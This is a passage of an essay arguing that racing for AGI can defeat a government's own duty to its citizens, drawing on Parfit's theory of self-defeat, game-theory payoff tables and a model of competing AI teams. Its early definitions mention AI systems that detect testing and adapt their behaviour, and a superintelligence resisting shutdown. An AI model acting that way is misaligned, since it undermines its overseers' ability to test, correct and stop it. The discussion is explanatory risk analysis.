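# When racing for advanced AI endangers a nation's own citizens: self-defeating partiality

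## The argument and the ideas it uses

Many people believe that a government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners. Some of them infer that their government must build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems before a rival does, usually with the United States and China in mind as the rivals. One reply accepts the belief but rejects the inference, because a race to build such systems may make loss of control over the technology, serious accidents, or war between great powers more likely. If those disasters would harm the racing country's own population as much as anyone else's, concern for that population is itself a reason to hold back.

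Philosophers use the word partiality for giving the interests of one's own people more weight than the equal interests of others. The reply is that partiality pursued by racing defeats itself or, in the philosopher Derek Parfit's terms, fails by its own aim. People can accept this reply without giving up their partiality or weakening it.

### Why a state might owe its own people more

Governments routinely act on partiality. They tax residents to fund schools and hospitals at home, spend far less abroad, and would probably lose office if they spent far more abroad than at home. The puzzle is why citizenship, which most people acquire by accident of birth, should matter morally at all.

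In "What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?" (1988), Robert Goodin argues that special duties to compatriots are general duties that the world has divided up. Everyone has a duty to see that people are safe. But if all the swimmers on a beach rush to save one drowning man, they get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. In the same way, each state is responsible for one population because people are better protected under that arrangement. On this view, a foreigner's life is worth no less than a citizen's, but protecting it is first the job of the foreigner's own state. Everyone remains responsible for people whom no state protects.

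In *On Nationality* (1995), David Miller argues that duties to compatriots come from the relationship itself. In his view, a nation is a community whose members recognise one another as belonging together, share a history and a public culture, and want to govern themselves. Membership is part of who people are, and it brings obligations much as friendship and family do. These obligations don't need to be derived from a duty to humanity at large. Everyone must still respect foreigners' basic rights, but compatriots owe each other more.

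The two views support the same priority but differ over what a government protects. Goodin's lifeguard looks after people's welfare. On Miller's view, a government also protects the nation's capacity to rule itself, so conquest would be a grave loss even if every citizen stayed alive and well fed. Anyone who argues for restraint from Miller's view has to take that loss into account.

### The technology and its dangers

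Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. They also describe how AGI might quickly lead to superintelligence. AI systems already do much of the engineering behind new AI systems. If better systems speed up that work, and faster work produces still better systems, capabilities could climb very steeply, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Sceptics dispute this, and Rendall and colleagues note their point that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before they change an economy.

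Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. It can arise without malice or an obvious mistake. Developers shape a system partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce that behaviour, so good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Testing only partly resolves this uncertainty because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour.

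Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Operators can limit the damage from a misaligned system as long as they can switch it off. A superintelligent system would have reason to prevent them from doing so, since it could achieve almost any goal more easily if it kept running. The worst outcome that writers on the subject consider is human extinction.

Racing means speeding up AI development to get ahead of a rival while taking less precaution. A country that invests heavily in AI without reducing precaution is not racing in this sense. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) distinguishes a rush to build superintelligence from the dominant American policy of keeping a general technological advantage over China. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025) reduces racing to two priorities, which are slowing competitors and avoiding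 anything that would slow the state's own frontier development, including rules it might impose on itself. Restraint means developing AI more slowly or more carefully than one could, alone or by agreement.

### The case for racing

The plainest official statement of the case for racing is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security, and its twelve members approved the report unanimously. Their top recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Commission listed two actions under this recommendation, neither of which concerns safety. It wanted multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud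 and data-centre companies, and a defence priority rating for the goods they need. It described AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence.

The commissioners aimed to benefit American citizens. Presenting their report in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, Cleveland (2024) described its 32 recommendations as ways to "safeguard Americans' security and economic opportunity".

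Eight months later, on July 23, 2025, the Trump administration made the race its official policy by releasing a plan titled "Winning the Race". The plan treats AI dominance as a foundation of national security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). The White House's web page for the plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, states that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that winning would bring flourishing, competitiveness and security "for the American people". In the plan's introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS reprinted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), the administration wrote that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" and promised to dismantle regulatory barriers it considered unnecessary.

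The White House plan also addressed danger. Its aims included better evaluation methods and investment in AI control and robustness. The race it described is broader than the Commission's, since it covers exports, technical standards and electricity supply as well as the most powerful models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that a race needs a finish line, and that nobody runs a race for GDP. The Commission named a finish line, while the administration mostly spoke of holding a position. But the language of victory has lasted. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

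Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the argument for racing from four assumptions. The first is that AGI is feasible soon. The second is that whoever controls it while competitors do not will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. The third is that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage. The fourth is that some other state is already racing or probably will. They quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on the stakes: "the free world's very survival will be at stake."

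Combined with the belief that a government must put its own people first, these assumptions make racing look like a duty. Racing is meant to spare citizens from subjection, the condition of people whose country has lost to a rival that keeps control of its own AI.

### The argument, premise by premise

The reply begins from the same belief about what governments owe.

1. A government must put its own citizens' basic safety first.
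2. Racing makes loss of control, accidents and war more likely than the available alternatives do.
3. These harms fall on its citizens as heavily as on foreigners.
4. The added harm to citizens exceeds what racing spares them, chiefly a rival's lead.

Therefore a government's duty to its citizens requires restraint, and cooperation with rivals where restraint alone is not enough.

Premise 1 is common ground. The commissioners and the White House appeal to something like it, and it is a modest form of partiality, giving priority to citizens' basic safety without implying that foreigners count for nothing. The argument would still work with a much stronger version. Even if a government gave foreign lives no weight, premises 2 and 4 would be unaffected, because they concern only harms and benefits to citizens.

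The second premise compares the danger of racing with the danger of the other things a government could actually do, such as building more slowly, negotiating limits or deterring a rival from rushing ahead. AI development might be dangerous at any speed, but that alone would be no objection to racing. The premise is a factual claim, even though the definition of racing includes some loss of precaution, because less precaution doesn't necessarily mean more danger overall. Precaution at home might add little safety if a less careful rival then builds the dangerous system first, and a government that races might use its lead for safety work at the end.

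Premise 3 sets this case apart from most disputes about national selfishness. When a rich country hoards vaccines or dumps its waste abroad, much of the harm falls on outsiders. A sufficiently partial government can disregard that harm, so critics have to argue that outsiders deserve more. But a superintelligent system out of human control would endanger citizens as well as foreigners, and in a war between nuclear powers the racing state would itself be a target. The conclusion needs only that the harm to citizens be great, whatever happens to others. The comparison with foreigners is included to rule out the idea that a nation could gain the benefits of winning the race while shifting the risk onto other countries.

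Most of the disagreement will be about premise 4. To judge it, a government would estimate how much racing raises the chance of each disaster and multiply that by how bad the disaster would be for its citizens. It would then do the same for how much racing lowers the chance of subjection. Both calculations depend on the changes in probability, not the overall levels. Racing might add little to the danger if a rival were certain to race anyway, because much of the danger would already exist. It would also do little to protect citizens from subjection if the rival were unlikely to win in any case. The government would count smaller effects too, including benefits that would come sooner, since AGI under human control might cure diseases and raise incomes. Someone who accepts the first three premises can still favour racing if they think a rival's victory would be worse for the same citizens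 than the risks of the race.

The conclusion mentions cooperation because one country's restraint may not protect its citizens. A system that escapes control in a rival's laboratory also endangers them, so a government that puts them first has reason to care how carefully the rival works. The same reasoning applies to China's government and its citizens as to America's.

### Citizens' interests and the power of the state

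The White House's sentences name two aims. The first is global dominance, which is a position the American state holds relative to other states. The second is the flourishing and security of people, and the argument concerns only this one. The drafters assumed that dominance brings flourishing and security. Power often does serve citizens, since a state too weak to deter an attack cannot keep them safe, but a state can also be dominant without its people flourishing or being secure.

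A state's power and its citizens' interest diverge most sharply if the state wins the race. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to give a state supremacy abroad would also give whoever controls it unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks and balances could contain. The haste and secrecy of a race would make this worse, because the public would have no say in the project. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. If that happened, the state would be stronger than ever, but its citizens would have lost their liberty to their own rulers. For them, this may be little better than subjection to a foreign government. On Miller's view of what a nation is, it would be a loss of the same kind, since the people would no longer govern themselves.

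The populations of both countries may be best off if neither side races. A state that ranks outcomes by its position relative to others may still prefer to race while its rival holds back. An analyst who infers "Americans are better off" from "the United States prefers" can therefore model the choice as the wrong game, one that includes a temptation to race that citizens have no reason to share.

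Leaders and companies have their own stakes in the race. A president who wins gains standing that citizens don't share, and one who holds back while a rival advances may lose votes at the next election. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying behind the race narrative comes from the technology industry, and compare it with earlier episodes in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. This doesn't prove that the threat is false, but it does make official enthusiasm for racing weak evidence that racing serves the public.

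### From national interest to a duty

Published versions of the argument appeal to national self-interest. Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of those who favour racing, including that states put their own survival and security first, and try to show that these assumptions imply a race is extremely dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in no one's self-interest, not even the likely winner's. They argue from self-interest because it is a less demanding standard than cosmopolitan morality, on which a country should race only if its victory would be much better for the world. Rendall and colleagues hold that avoiding a race to superintelligence is a "vital interest" of each of the two powers.

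A duty to compatriots lies between self-interest and cosmopolitan morality, because it is a moral demand but favours some people over others. Much of the evidence about self-interest also applies to this duty, since anything that makes a race likely to kill Americans is relevant to both. But basing the argument on the duty instead of self-interest changes it in several ways.

If a government has a duty to protect its citizens, failing in that duty wrongs them and is not merely a foolish misjudgment of the state's interest. The duty also limits the risks officials may take. A trustee may not stake a ward's money on a long shot, even at odds he would accept for his own savings. Similarly, if officials hold citizens' safety in trust, a leader's willingness to take risks is not enough to justify even a small chance of national ruin. The same standard applies to restraint, because holding back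 is also a risk when a rival may not hold back.

Framing the argument around what a government owes its citizens, rather than national survival, also creates difficulties. National survival is a fairly narrow aim, while a government plausibly owes its citizens protection of their freedom and self-government as well as their lives. Each addition makes subjection to a rival look worse, which helps the case for racing. A majority of citizens might also vote to race with full knowledge of the danger. A government that sees itself as the voters' agent would then have some reason to comply, while one that sees itself as a trustee would have to ask what it owes to the citizens who voted against racing and to the children who had no vote.

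## What it means for partiality to defeat itself

A government partial to its own citizens could defeat its own aim in two ways if it races. Racing might leave its citizens worse off whatever the rival does. Or racing might be the best each government can do for its own citizens given what the other does, yet leave both populations worse off if both race than if neither does. Derek Parfit raised the second possibility about ordinary morality in his 1979 article *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* and defined both precisely in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

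### Parfit's definitions

Parfit describes a moral theory by the aims it gives people. Partiality gives the American government the aim that Americans fare as well as possible, and the Chinese government the same aim for the Chinese. A government successfully follows the theory if it does whichever available act best achieves its aim. A theory is directly individually self-defeating when it is certain that anyone who successfully follows it will achieve his own aims less well than if he had not. It is directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if all members of a group successfully follow it, they will achieve each member's aims less well than if none of them had.

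Partiality cannot be individually self-defeating. Parfit proves this for self-interest, and his proof also applies to partiality. A government follows partiality successfully only if it does whatever is best for its own people, so it could not have served them better by doing something else. If racing harms citizens whatever the rival does, a government that races for their sake has misapplied partiality. Its policy of racing is self-defeating because it harms the people it was meant to serve.

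The word "directly" limits the charge to damage from acts that follow the theory. Parfit treats damage from people's dispositions separately, as indirect self-defeat. A government so anxious to protect its people that it sees threats everywhere may serve them badly. On Parfit's reasoning this would not discredit partiality, because under partiality the government ought to cure itself of the anxiety if it could.

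A theory can be collectively self-defeating even if no one makes a mistake. Parfit finds that this can happen when the theory gives people different aims, each person's success depends partly on what others do, and no one's choice affects anyone else's choice. It could not happen if everyone had the same aim, such as the good of all humanity, because whenever people's acts together produced the best outcome, each person would have followed the theory.

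His central example concerns two parents who cannot communicate. Each can save his own child from some harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. Whatever the other parent does, each parent makes his own child better off by saving that child. But if both do so, both children suffer the greater harm, when they would have suffered only the lesser one if each parent had saved the other's child. In a starker version, each parent has four children in mortal danger and can save either one of his own or three of the other's. If both save their own, they save two children in total instead of six.

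Neither parent is selfish, and Parfit insists that the problem comes from giving some people priority, whoever they are. Two lawyers who each put their own client first can leave both clients worse off than if neither had. He extends the point to governments, most of which believe they ought to put their own citizens first. If all of them do so, all their citizens may fare worse than if none had.

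### From certainty to risk

Parfit's original definitions of self-defeat require certainty, but a race to superintelligence brings only a chance of disaster. A country might race, get lucky and leave its citizens better off. Because racing is not certain to make them worse off, the partiality behind it would not count as self-defeating under those definitions.

Parfit defines a "Risky Dilemma" as one in which people who each give themselves an expected benefit are certain to reduce everyone's expected benefit, or to impose an expected harm on everyone. An expected benefit is the size of a possible benefit multiplied by its probability. For governments, racing is individually self-defeating if it gives a country's own citizens a worse expected outcome than restraint does, whatever the rival chooses. Partiality is collectively self-defeating if every population has a worse expected outcome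 when each government does what is best in expectation for its own citizens than when none does.

Under the restated definitions, whether a choice is self-defeating depends on what the government had reason to expect, so good luck does not justify a reckless race. The answer also depends on estimates of the danger, and two governments with different evidence can reasonably disagree about whether racing is self-defeating.

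### Three races in numbers

Three small tables, simpler than published models of the AI race, are enough to show how the verdict changes with the size and source of the danger. The numbers are invented. Suppose that racing brings a country's own citizens a benefit of 4, whether or not the rival races, and that each country that races imposes an expected harm of 3 on both populations. That harm could be, for example, a 3 per cent chance of a disaster that people would rate as a harm of 100. If both countries race, two independent 3 per cent chances combine to slightly less than 6 per cent, which the table rounds to a harm of 6. In each cell, the first number is the result for A's citizens and the second is for B's.

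| Cost of 3 per racer | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | −2, −2 | 1, −3 |
| **A holds back** | −3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B races, A's citizens get −2 if A races too and −3 if it holds back. If B holds back, A's citizens get 1 if A races and 0 if it also holds back. Racing is therefore better for A's citizens whatever B does, and the same is true for B's citizens. But if both governments race, both populations get −2, when they would have gotten 0 if both had held back.

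This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The name comes from a story about two suspects questioned separately. In Parfit's version, each gets ten years if both confess and two years if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets twelve. Confessing shortens a man's own sentence by two years whatever the other does, but if both confess, each serves eight years more than if both had stayed silent. The race in the table is collectively self-defeating in the same way, because each government does the best it can for its own citizens, given the other's choice, yet both countries' citizens end up worse off than under mutual restraint.

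Now raise the cost to 5 per racer and leave everything else alone.

| Cost of 5 per racer | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | −6, −6 | −1, −5 |
| **A holds back** | −5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Racing now harms a country's own citizens more than it benefits them. If the rival races, they get −5 from restraint and −6 from racing; if it holds back, they get 0 and −1. Racing is therefore individually self-defeating here, and a government that puts its citizens first should hold back even if it is sure that the rival will race.

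The loss from racing need not grow with the number of racers. If both projects use the same methods to control their systems, the methods may work for both or fail for both, so a second project adds little to the danger. In the third table, the loss of 5 applies only once, however many countries race.

| Cost of 5, falling once | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | −1, −1 | −1, −5 |
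| **A holds back** | −5, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A's citizens do better when A holds back too. If B races, the harm occurs whatever A does, so A's citizens do better when A also races and gets the benefit of 4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone.

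Racing gives a country's own citizens a benefit *g*, and each country that races imposes a cost *c* on both populations. Racing therefore changes the result for a country's own citizens by *g* − *c* whatever the rival does, so it serves them if *g* is larger than *c*. A mutual race hurts both populations if 2*c* is larger than *g*. With a benefit of 4, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the cost per racer is between 2 and 4. If the cost is below 2, both populations gain from a mutual race, so partiality does not defeat itself. If the cost is above 4, a country's own citizens lose from racing even if it races alone. A cost that is incurred only once, however many countries race, never produces a prisoner's dilemma. Both populations gain from racing if that cost is below 4, and the game is a stag hunt if it is above 4.

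A more dangerous technology can thus make the strategic problem easier, because a government has no incentive to race once the danger to its own people exceeds the prize. But governments also have to know that the danger is this large. If A estimates the harm per racer at 3 and B estimates it at 5, A will race and B will hold back, each in good faith. B then has a reason to show A its evidence.

### When to stop alone and when to seek agreement

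Only the second table supports stopping unilaterally. The other two support different kinds of agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government can gain for its citizens by cheating even if it is convinced its rival will keep its word, since 1 is better than 0. An agreement therefore needs verification and probably a penalty as well. A penalty worth more than 1 to the citizens of any country that races would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. In the stag hunt, neither government gains by cheating if the other is holding back, so each needs only enough assurance that the other is doing so.

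The greater the danger, the less assurance a nation needs that its rival will hold back. In the stag hunt above, racing yields −1 for certain. Holding back yields 0 if the rival holds back and −5 if it races, so restraint is better only if the chance that the rival races is below 20 per cent. If the harm from the disaster rises from 5 to 20, racing yields −16 and holding back against a racer yields −20. Restraint is then better as long as that chance is below 80 per cent. When the danger is great enough, a nation partial to its own citizens can therefore have reason to hold back even if its rival will probably race.

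The tables count the share of the danger borne by citizens whose government holds back alone, but leave out any further loss from subjection to a rival that takes the lead. That loss would matter most in the second table, where restraint beats racing by only 1 when the rival races. If that loss exceeded 1, racing would become the better reply to a racing rival, and the game would become a stag hunt. The case for stopping alone is therefore fragile unless the danger of racing exceeds its benefit by a wide margin.

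Two governments probably never face a pure prisoner's dilemma. Parfit discusses the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which people often described as one. By that reasoning, if only one side secretly developed new weapons, it might later dictate to the other. If both did, they would stay equal, but at great expense and with continued insecurity. Parfit grants that this might hold for secret research, but doubts that it holds for producing and deploying weapons, which each side can see. He also doubts that progress in research alone would let either side dictate to the other. The two governments also faced similar decisions repeatedly. If one held back this year, its rival might hold back the next, so arming was no longer clearly better for either.

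The same doubts apply to AI, to the extent that governments can watch each other's projects and respond. A government then cannot work out its best choice from one year's payoffs, because its choice now may change what its rival does later, though this does not prove that restraint is best.

The stag hunt raises a problem for the definition. If both governments race, each is doing the best it can for its own citizens, given what the other is doing. The same is true if both hold back. Parfit considers cases with this structure and declines to call them self-defeating. In his view, a theory that permits both a good joint outcome and a bad one is merely "indeterminate", because it does not direct people towards the best outcome or away from it. By his standard, only the first table shows partiality collectively defeating itself, although partiality in the stag hunt still allows a race that neither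 government wants.

### Does collective failure count against partiality?

Parfit thinks that defeating itself counts against partiality, and he argues this by contrasting partiality with self-interest. In a prisoner's dilemma, self-interested people all do worse than they could have, but he does not count this as a failure of the theory that tells them to be self-interested. The theory is only about what each person should do for himself, and it is correct about that. It need not produce a good result if everyone follows it, just as a football coach's tactics need not work once the opposing team adopts them.

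A moral theory is different, Parfit argues, because on most views morality tells us how we should all act. Followers of Kant ask what each person could rationally want everyone to do, and no parent could rationally want all parents to save their own children if all the children would then suffer more. Others regard morality as rules that the members of a society would agree on, and those members would not agree on rules that made things worse for all of them. Parfit adds that people who believe in duties to their own children care whether the children are safe, so if following the duty leaves every child in greater danger, they have lost something that matters by their own standards.

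Parfit therefore proposes to revise common-sense morality only where it defeats itself. If everyone giving priority to their own people would leave all those people worse off, everyone should ideally stop doing so. In practice some will not comply, so he adds a threshold. He imagines poor fishermen feeding their children from a declining fish stock. Each can feed his own children slightly better by fishing without limit, but if all do so, the children go much hungrier. There must be some smallest number of fishermen who, by all limiting their catch, would leave even their own children better off than if nobody did. Each fisherman should limit his catch if he believes that at least that many will do the same.

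With two governments, the threshold is two. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a government that holds back alone leaves its citizens at −3, worse than the −2 they get when both race. If both hold back, their citizens get 0. Under the revised morality, each government should hold back only if it expects the other to. Parfit similarly thinks governments should be able to set aside their own people's priority in cases where every country's population would gain from it.

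The revision requires people to do less for their own than they could. A fisherman who limits his catch does worse for his own children than if he took a little more, however many others limit theirs. Likewise, a government that keeps to mutual restraint accepts 0 for its citizens when it could secretly have obtained 1. Both populations do better when both governments show restraint than when neither does, but someone who holds partiality without qualification has not yet been given a reason to accept the sacrifice.

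### The philosophers' replies

One reply is that ordinary morality needs no revision because it already contains the remedy. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a critical notice of Parfit's book, credits this reply to the philosopher Arthur Kuflik. On Kuflik's account, common-sense morality already requires the fishermen to make a joint effort to limit the catch if they can, and it is unfair for any of them to let his children benefit from other families' restraint while he fishes freely. Adams reports that Parfit came to accept the point. If Kuflik is right, a government can believe it has special duties to its citizens and still think it wrong to cheat on a rival that is holding back. However, its reason would be fairness to the rival's people rather than partiality, and a very partial government might not be moved by that reason.

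Adams adds that Parfit's charge applies to fewer cases than it seems to. General partiality defeats itself only if it leaves everyone's people worse off. In most cases where loyalty and impartial concern conflict, Adams thinks, some people's families or fellow citizens gain from general partiality and others' lose. Such a result may be unjust, but it is not self-defeating. Suppose that in the first table country A would gain 7 from racing because it is far ahead, while B would still gain 4. A mutual race then leaves A's citizens at 1 and B's at −2. A's partiality benefits A's citizens, so a critic would have to object on behalf of B's. The argument from self-defeat therefore depends on the danger being large compared with what even the stronger side expects to gain.

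Where everyone does gain from cooperation, Adams finds no deep conflict between loyalty and impartial concern, because nobody can reasonably feel betrayed by his own protectors. This helps the case for restraint, since a president who signs an agreement that makes Americans safer has not sacrificed their interests to those of foreigners, even if foreigners gain as much.

Adams also questions whether bad results would show that common-sense morality had failed. He distinguishes aims about outcomes from aims to act in a certain way. A doctor with the second kind of aim does her best for the patient in front of her, even if she foresees that she will then lack the money for equipment that would help later patients more. She has not failed by her own standard, because she never aimed to provide the best treatment overall. A government might similarly hold that its duty is to defend its people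 now, regardless of which defence policy would have the best results if every state adopted it.

This reply is not very convincing for basic safety. Parfit observes that if someone else has a better chance of saving my child, I would be wrong to insist on making the attempt myself, because what matters is that the child is safe. A citizen facing an out-of-control superintelligent system is in much the same position, and would hardly mind whether her own government's effort or a joint one protected her. Adams's point is stronger for self-government, which Miller counts among the things a nation protects, because a people cannot have self-government simply by having someone else produce it for them.

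*Philosophical Studies* published two further articles on Parfit's argument, *Parfit on directly collectively self-defeating moral theories* (Mendola, 1986) and *Parfit's unified theory of morality* (Gruzalski, 1986). The conclusion of the second bears closely on international rivalry. Bart Gruzalski holds that the charge of self-defeat fails to the extent that duties to one's own people concern comparative goods, whose value depends on how much others have. A parent who wants his child to be well educated can gain from cooperating with other parents. But if each parent wants his child to be better educated than the others' children, they cannot all succeed.

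The three tables show this. Suppose a government cares only about its citizens' lead over the rival's, and so subtracts the rival's result from its own. In every table, racing alone is then worth 4, holding back alone is worth −4, and the outcome is worth 0 if both race or both hold back, so the three games become identical. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and when both governments race, neither loses anything it values, even when both populations end up at −6. Whether racing defeats itself therefore depends on whether a government aims at its citizens' welfare or at their position relative to others.

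### Do rival states have to ask what "we" should do?

Parfit's argument for revising partiality relies on the question "How should we all act?" Fishermen who share a lake can ask it naturally because they meet every day, their children will grow up together, and they can shame anyone who cheats. It is less obvious that the American and Chinese governments have to ask it. Parfit uses "we" to mean the members of any group, and two governments that endanger each other's people are a group in that sense. But such a group may have no common purpose and no shared sense that its members answer to one another.

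Kantians would say that this makes no difference, because the question binds every rational agent. People who think of morality as what a society's members would agree on could resist more easily, by denying that rival states belong to one society. Adams resists on other grounds, calling it an "implausibly romantic constraint" to judge a moral theory by what would happen if everyone followed it perfectly, when no one expects that to happen. He accepts that a moral code should be fit to teach and practise in public, but teaching it to real people, who misjudge the facts and often act badly, may have very different results from perfect compliance. For rival states, this suggests using history and experience to find out what actually happens when governments openly adopt the maxim that each must put its own citizens first.

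Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, argues that every plausible moral theory sometimes leads people who all follow it to a worse result than they could have reached. In one of his cases, a thousand people in separate booths choose between two options. If all choose the first, each gains 99, and if all choose the second, each gains 100. If they split, those who chose the first gain 10 and those who chose the second lose 100,000. Budolfson thinks each person ought to choose the first option, even though they all know they would do better if everyone chose the second. Anyone who agrees cannot reject partiality just because it too sometimes fails collectively. The case also resembles an extreme stag hunt, in which being the only one to cooperate is ruinous. A government that has good reason to expect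 its rival not to hold back can't decide what to do by asking what would happen if everyone held back.

### What partiality recommends when governments can talk

Two conclusions are possible, and the evidence for them differs. The first is that partiality is mistaken, at least where it defeats itself, and that governments should give it up in those cases. This conclusion depends on the premise that an acceptable morality must succeed when everyone follows it, which Adams and Budolfson give good reasons to doubt. To accept it, governments would also have to abandon the belief that the case for racing starts from.

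The second conclusion is that following partiality correctly often means cooperating. This doesn't depend on any view about the nature of morality. In Parfit's example, the parents do badly only because they cannot communicate. If they could, each could help his own child by promising to save the other's child on condition that the other parent promises the same. The other parent will save my child only because I promised, so the promise is the best thing I can do for my child. Parfit concludes that, under ordinary morality itself, parents should make this joint conditional promise. They don't need to love each other's children or share any project beyond the exchange.

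A government successfully follows partiality only if it chooses the best act available to it. Because governments can communicate, those acts include making a conditional offer. Officials who start racing because the first table shows that racing is better whatever the rival does have overlooked this option. If a checkable agreement could move both countries from −2 to 0, that omission leaves the officials' own citizens worse off.

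Parfit can rely on the ordinary belief that parents who exchange promises should keep them. That belief is weaker between rival states, and in a prisoner's dilemma each state can still gain by cheating after both have signed an agreement. A partial government therefore has reason to want an agreement that it could not profitably break itself, since its rival will accept nothing less. If no such agreement is available and the dangers are those of the first table, then under partiality a government should still race. A critic of racing would have to argue that partiality is wrong, or that the danger to the government's own citizens is greater than the first table assumes.

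## Does racing make loss of control and accidents more likely?

In the tables above, the advice to a government depended on *c*, the expected harm that each racing country adds. Premise 2 is about this added danger, not the total. Suppose AI developed in a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Racing adds one percentage point if the chance would have been 9 per cent without the race, and eight points if it would have been 2 per cent.

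### How haste could weaken control

The simplest mechanism is lack of time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it with a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. At any moment, a developer has a safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the highest level it has reached. Development is safe while the frontier stays within the range. Testing can show a developer that it is about to leave the range, but this is of little use if the race keeps it from stopping.

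If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. They would have to learn twice as much per month to know as much about control when they reach the next level. They are more likely to learn less per month, because competition also gives developers a reason to move staff, money and computing power from safety to capabilities. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that OpenAI broke this promise, and it disbanded the team in 2024. Safety work can clearly lose resources to other priorities inside a company, though competition with a rival may not be the reason.

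Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe the opposing view, that faster development speeds up safety research too. Researchers may need powerful systems to study, since what they learn from weaker ones may not apply to them. Powerful systems could also do some of the safety research themselves, as OpenAI once planned. If so, slowing down would delay safety research along with the danger and gain little. This is a good objection to slowing everything down equally, but a weaker one to building a more capable system and then pausing to study it, since developers would then have both the better system and the time. A racing developer can't pause like this unless it is far enough ahead to give up part of its lead for safety.

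Some safeguards also depend on institutions, which faster AI research does little to speed up. Legislatures need time to debate and pass laws, and the public needs to know what developers are doing. A race makes both harder, because developers who hide their methods from rivals also hide them from outside critics. Rendall and colleagues add that American and Chinese researchers would find it much harder to work together on safety. Haste could also lead to the accidental release of a dangerous system. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, points out that developers in a hurry will find it harder to build safeguards against accidental or unauthorised release.

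Katzke and Futerman argue that AI could give a state a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities rose extremely fast, which is also when control would be hardest. Anyone who expects that advantage should therefore also expect the danger of losing control. But a careful project might face the same rapid rise, so this part of their argument is mostly about the danger of building superintelligence at all. Their narrower claim about racing itself is that competition moves resources out of research on control and tempts states to take quicker, more dangerous routes.

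The least cautious developer may also determine when a dangerous system gets built. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten developers independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe enough to build, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40 per cent, even though none is reckless. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. This problem would exist even if nobody hurried, because it comes from the number of developers. Racing makes it worse if cautious developers lower their standards for fear of losing to careless ones.

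### A model of competing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of the fear that racing makes disaster more likely. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The winner depends mostly on capability if *μ* is large, but if *μ* is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable rival by taking fewer precautions.

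A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility to the rival. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a government, *e* would reflect how bad the government thinks subjection would be for its citizens, compared with a catastrophe.

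In the model, a team without rivals would choose complete safety, because the only benefit of cutting precautions is a better chance of finishing first. All the danger therefore comes from competition.

Suppose that there are *n* teams and that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the AI works with probability *s*, and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. The cut therefore gains it *εse*/*μ*. The cost is *ε*/*n*, the added chance of disaster multiplied by the chance that the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens when

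*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*.

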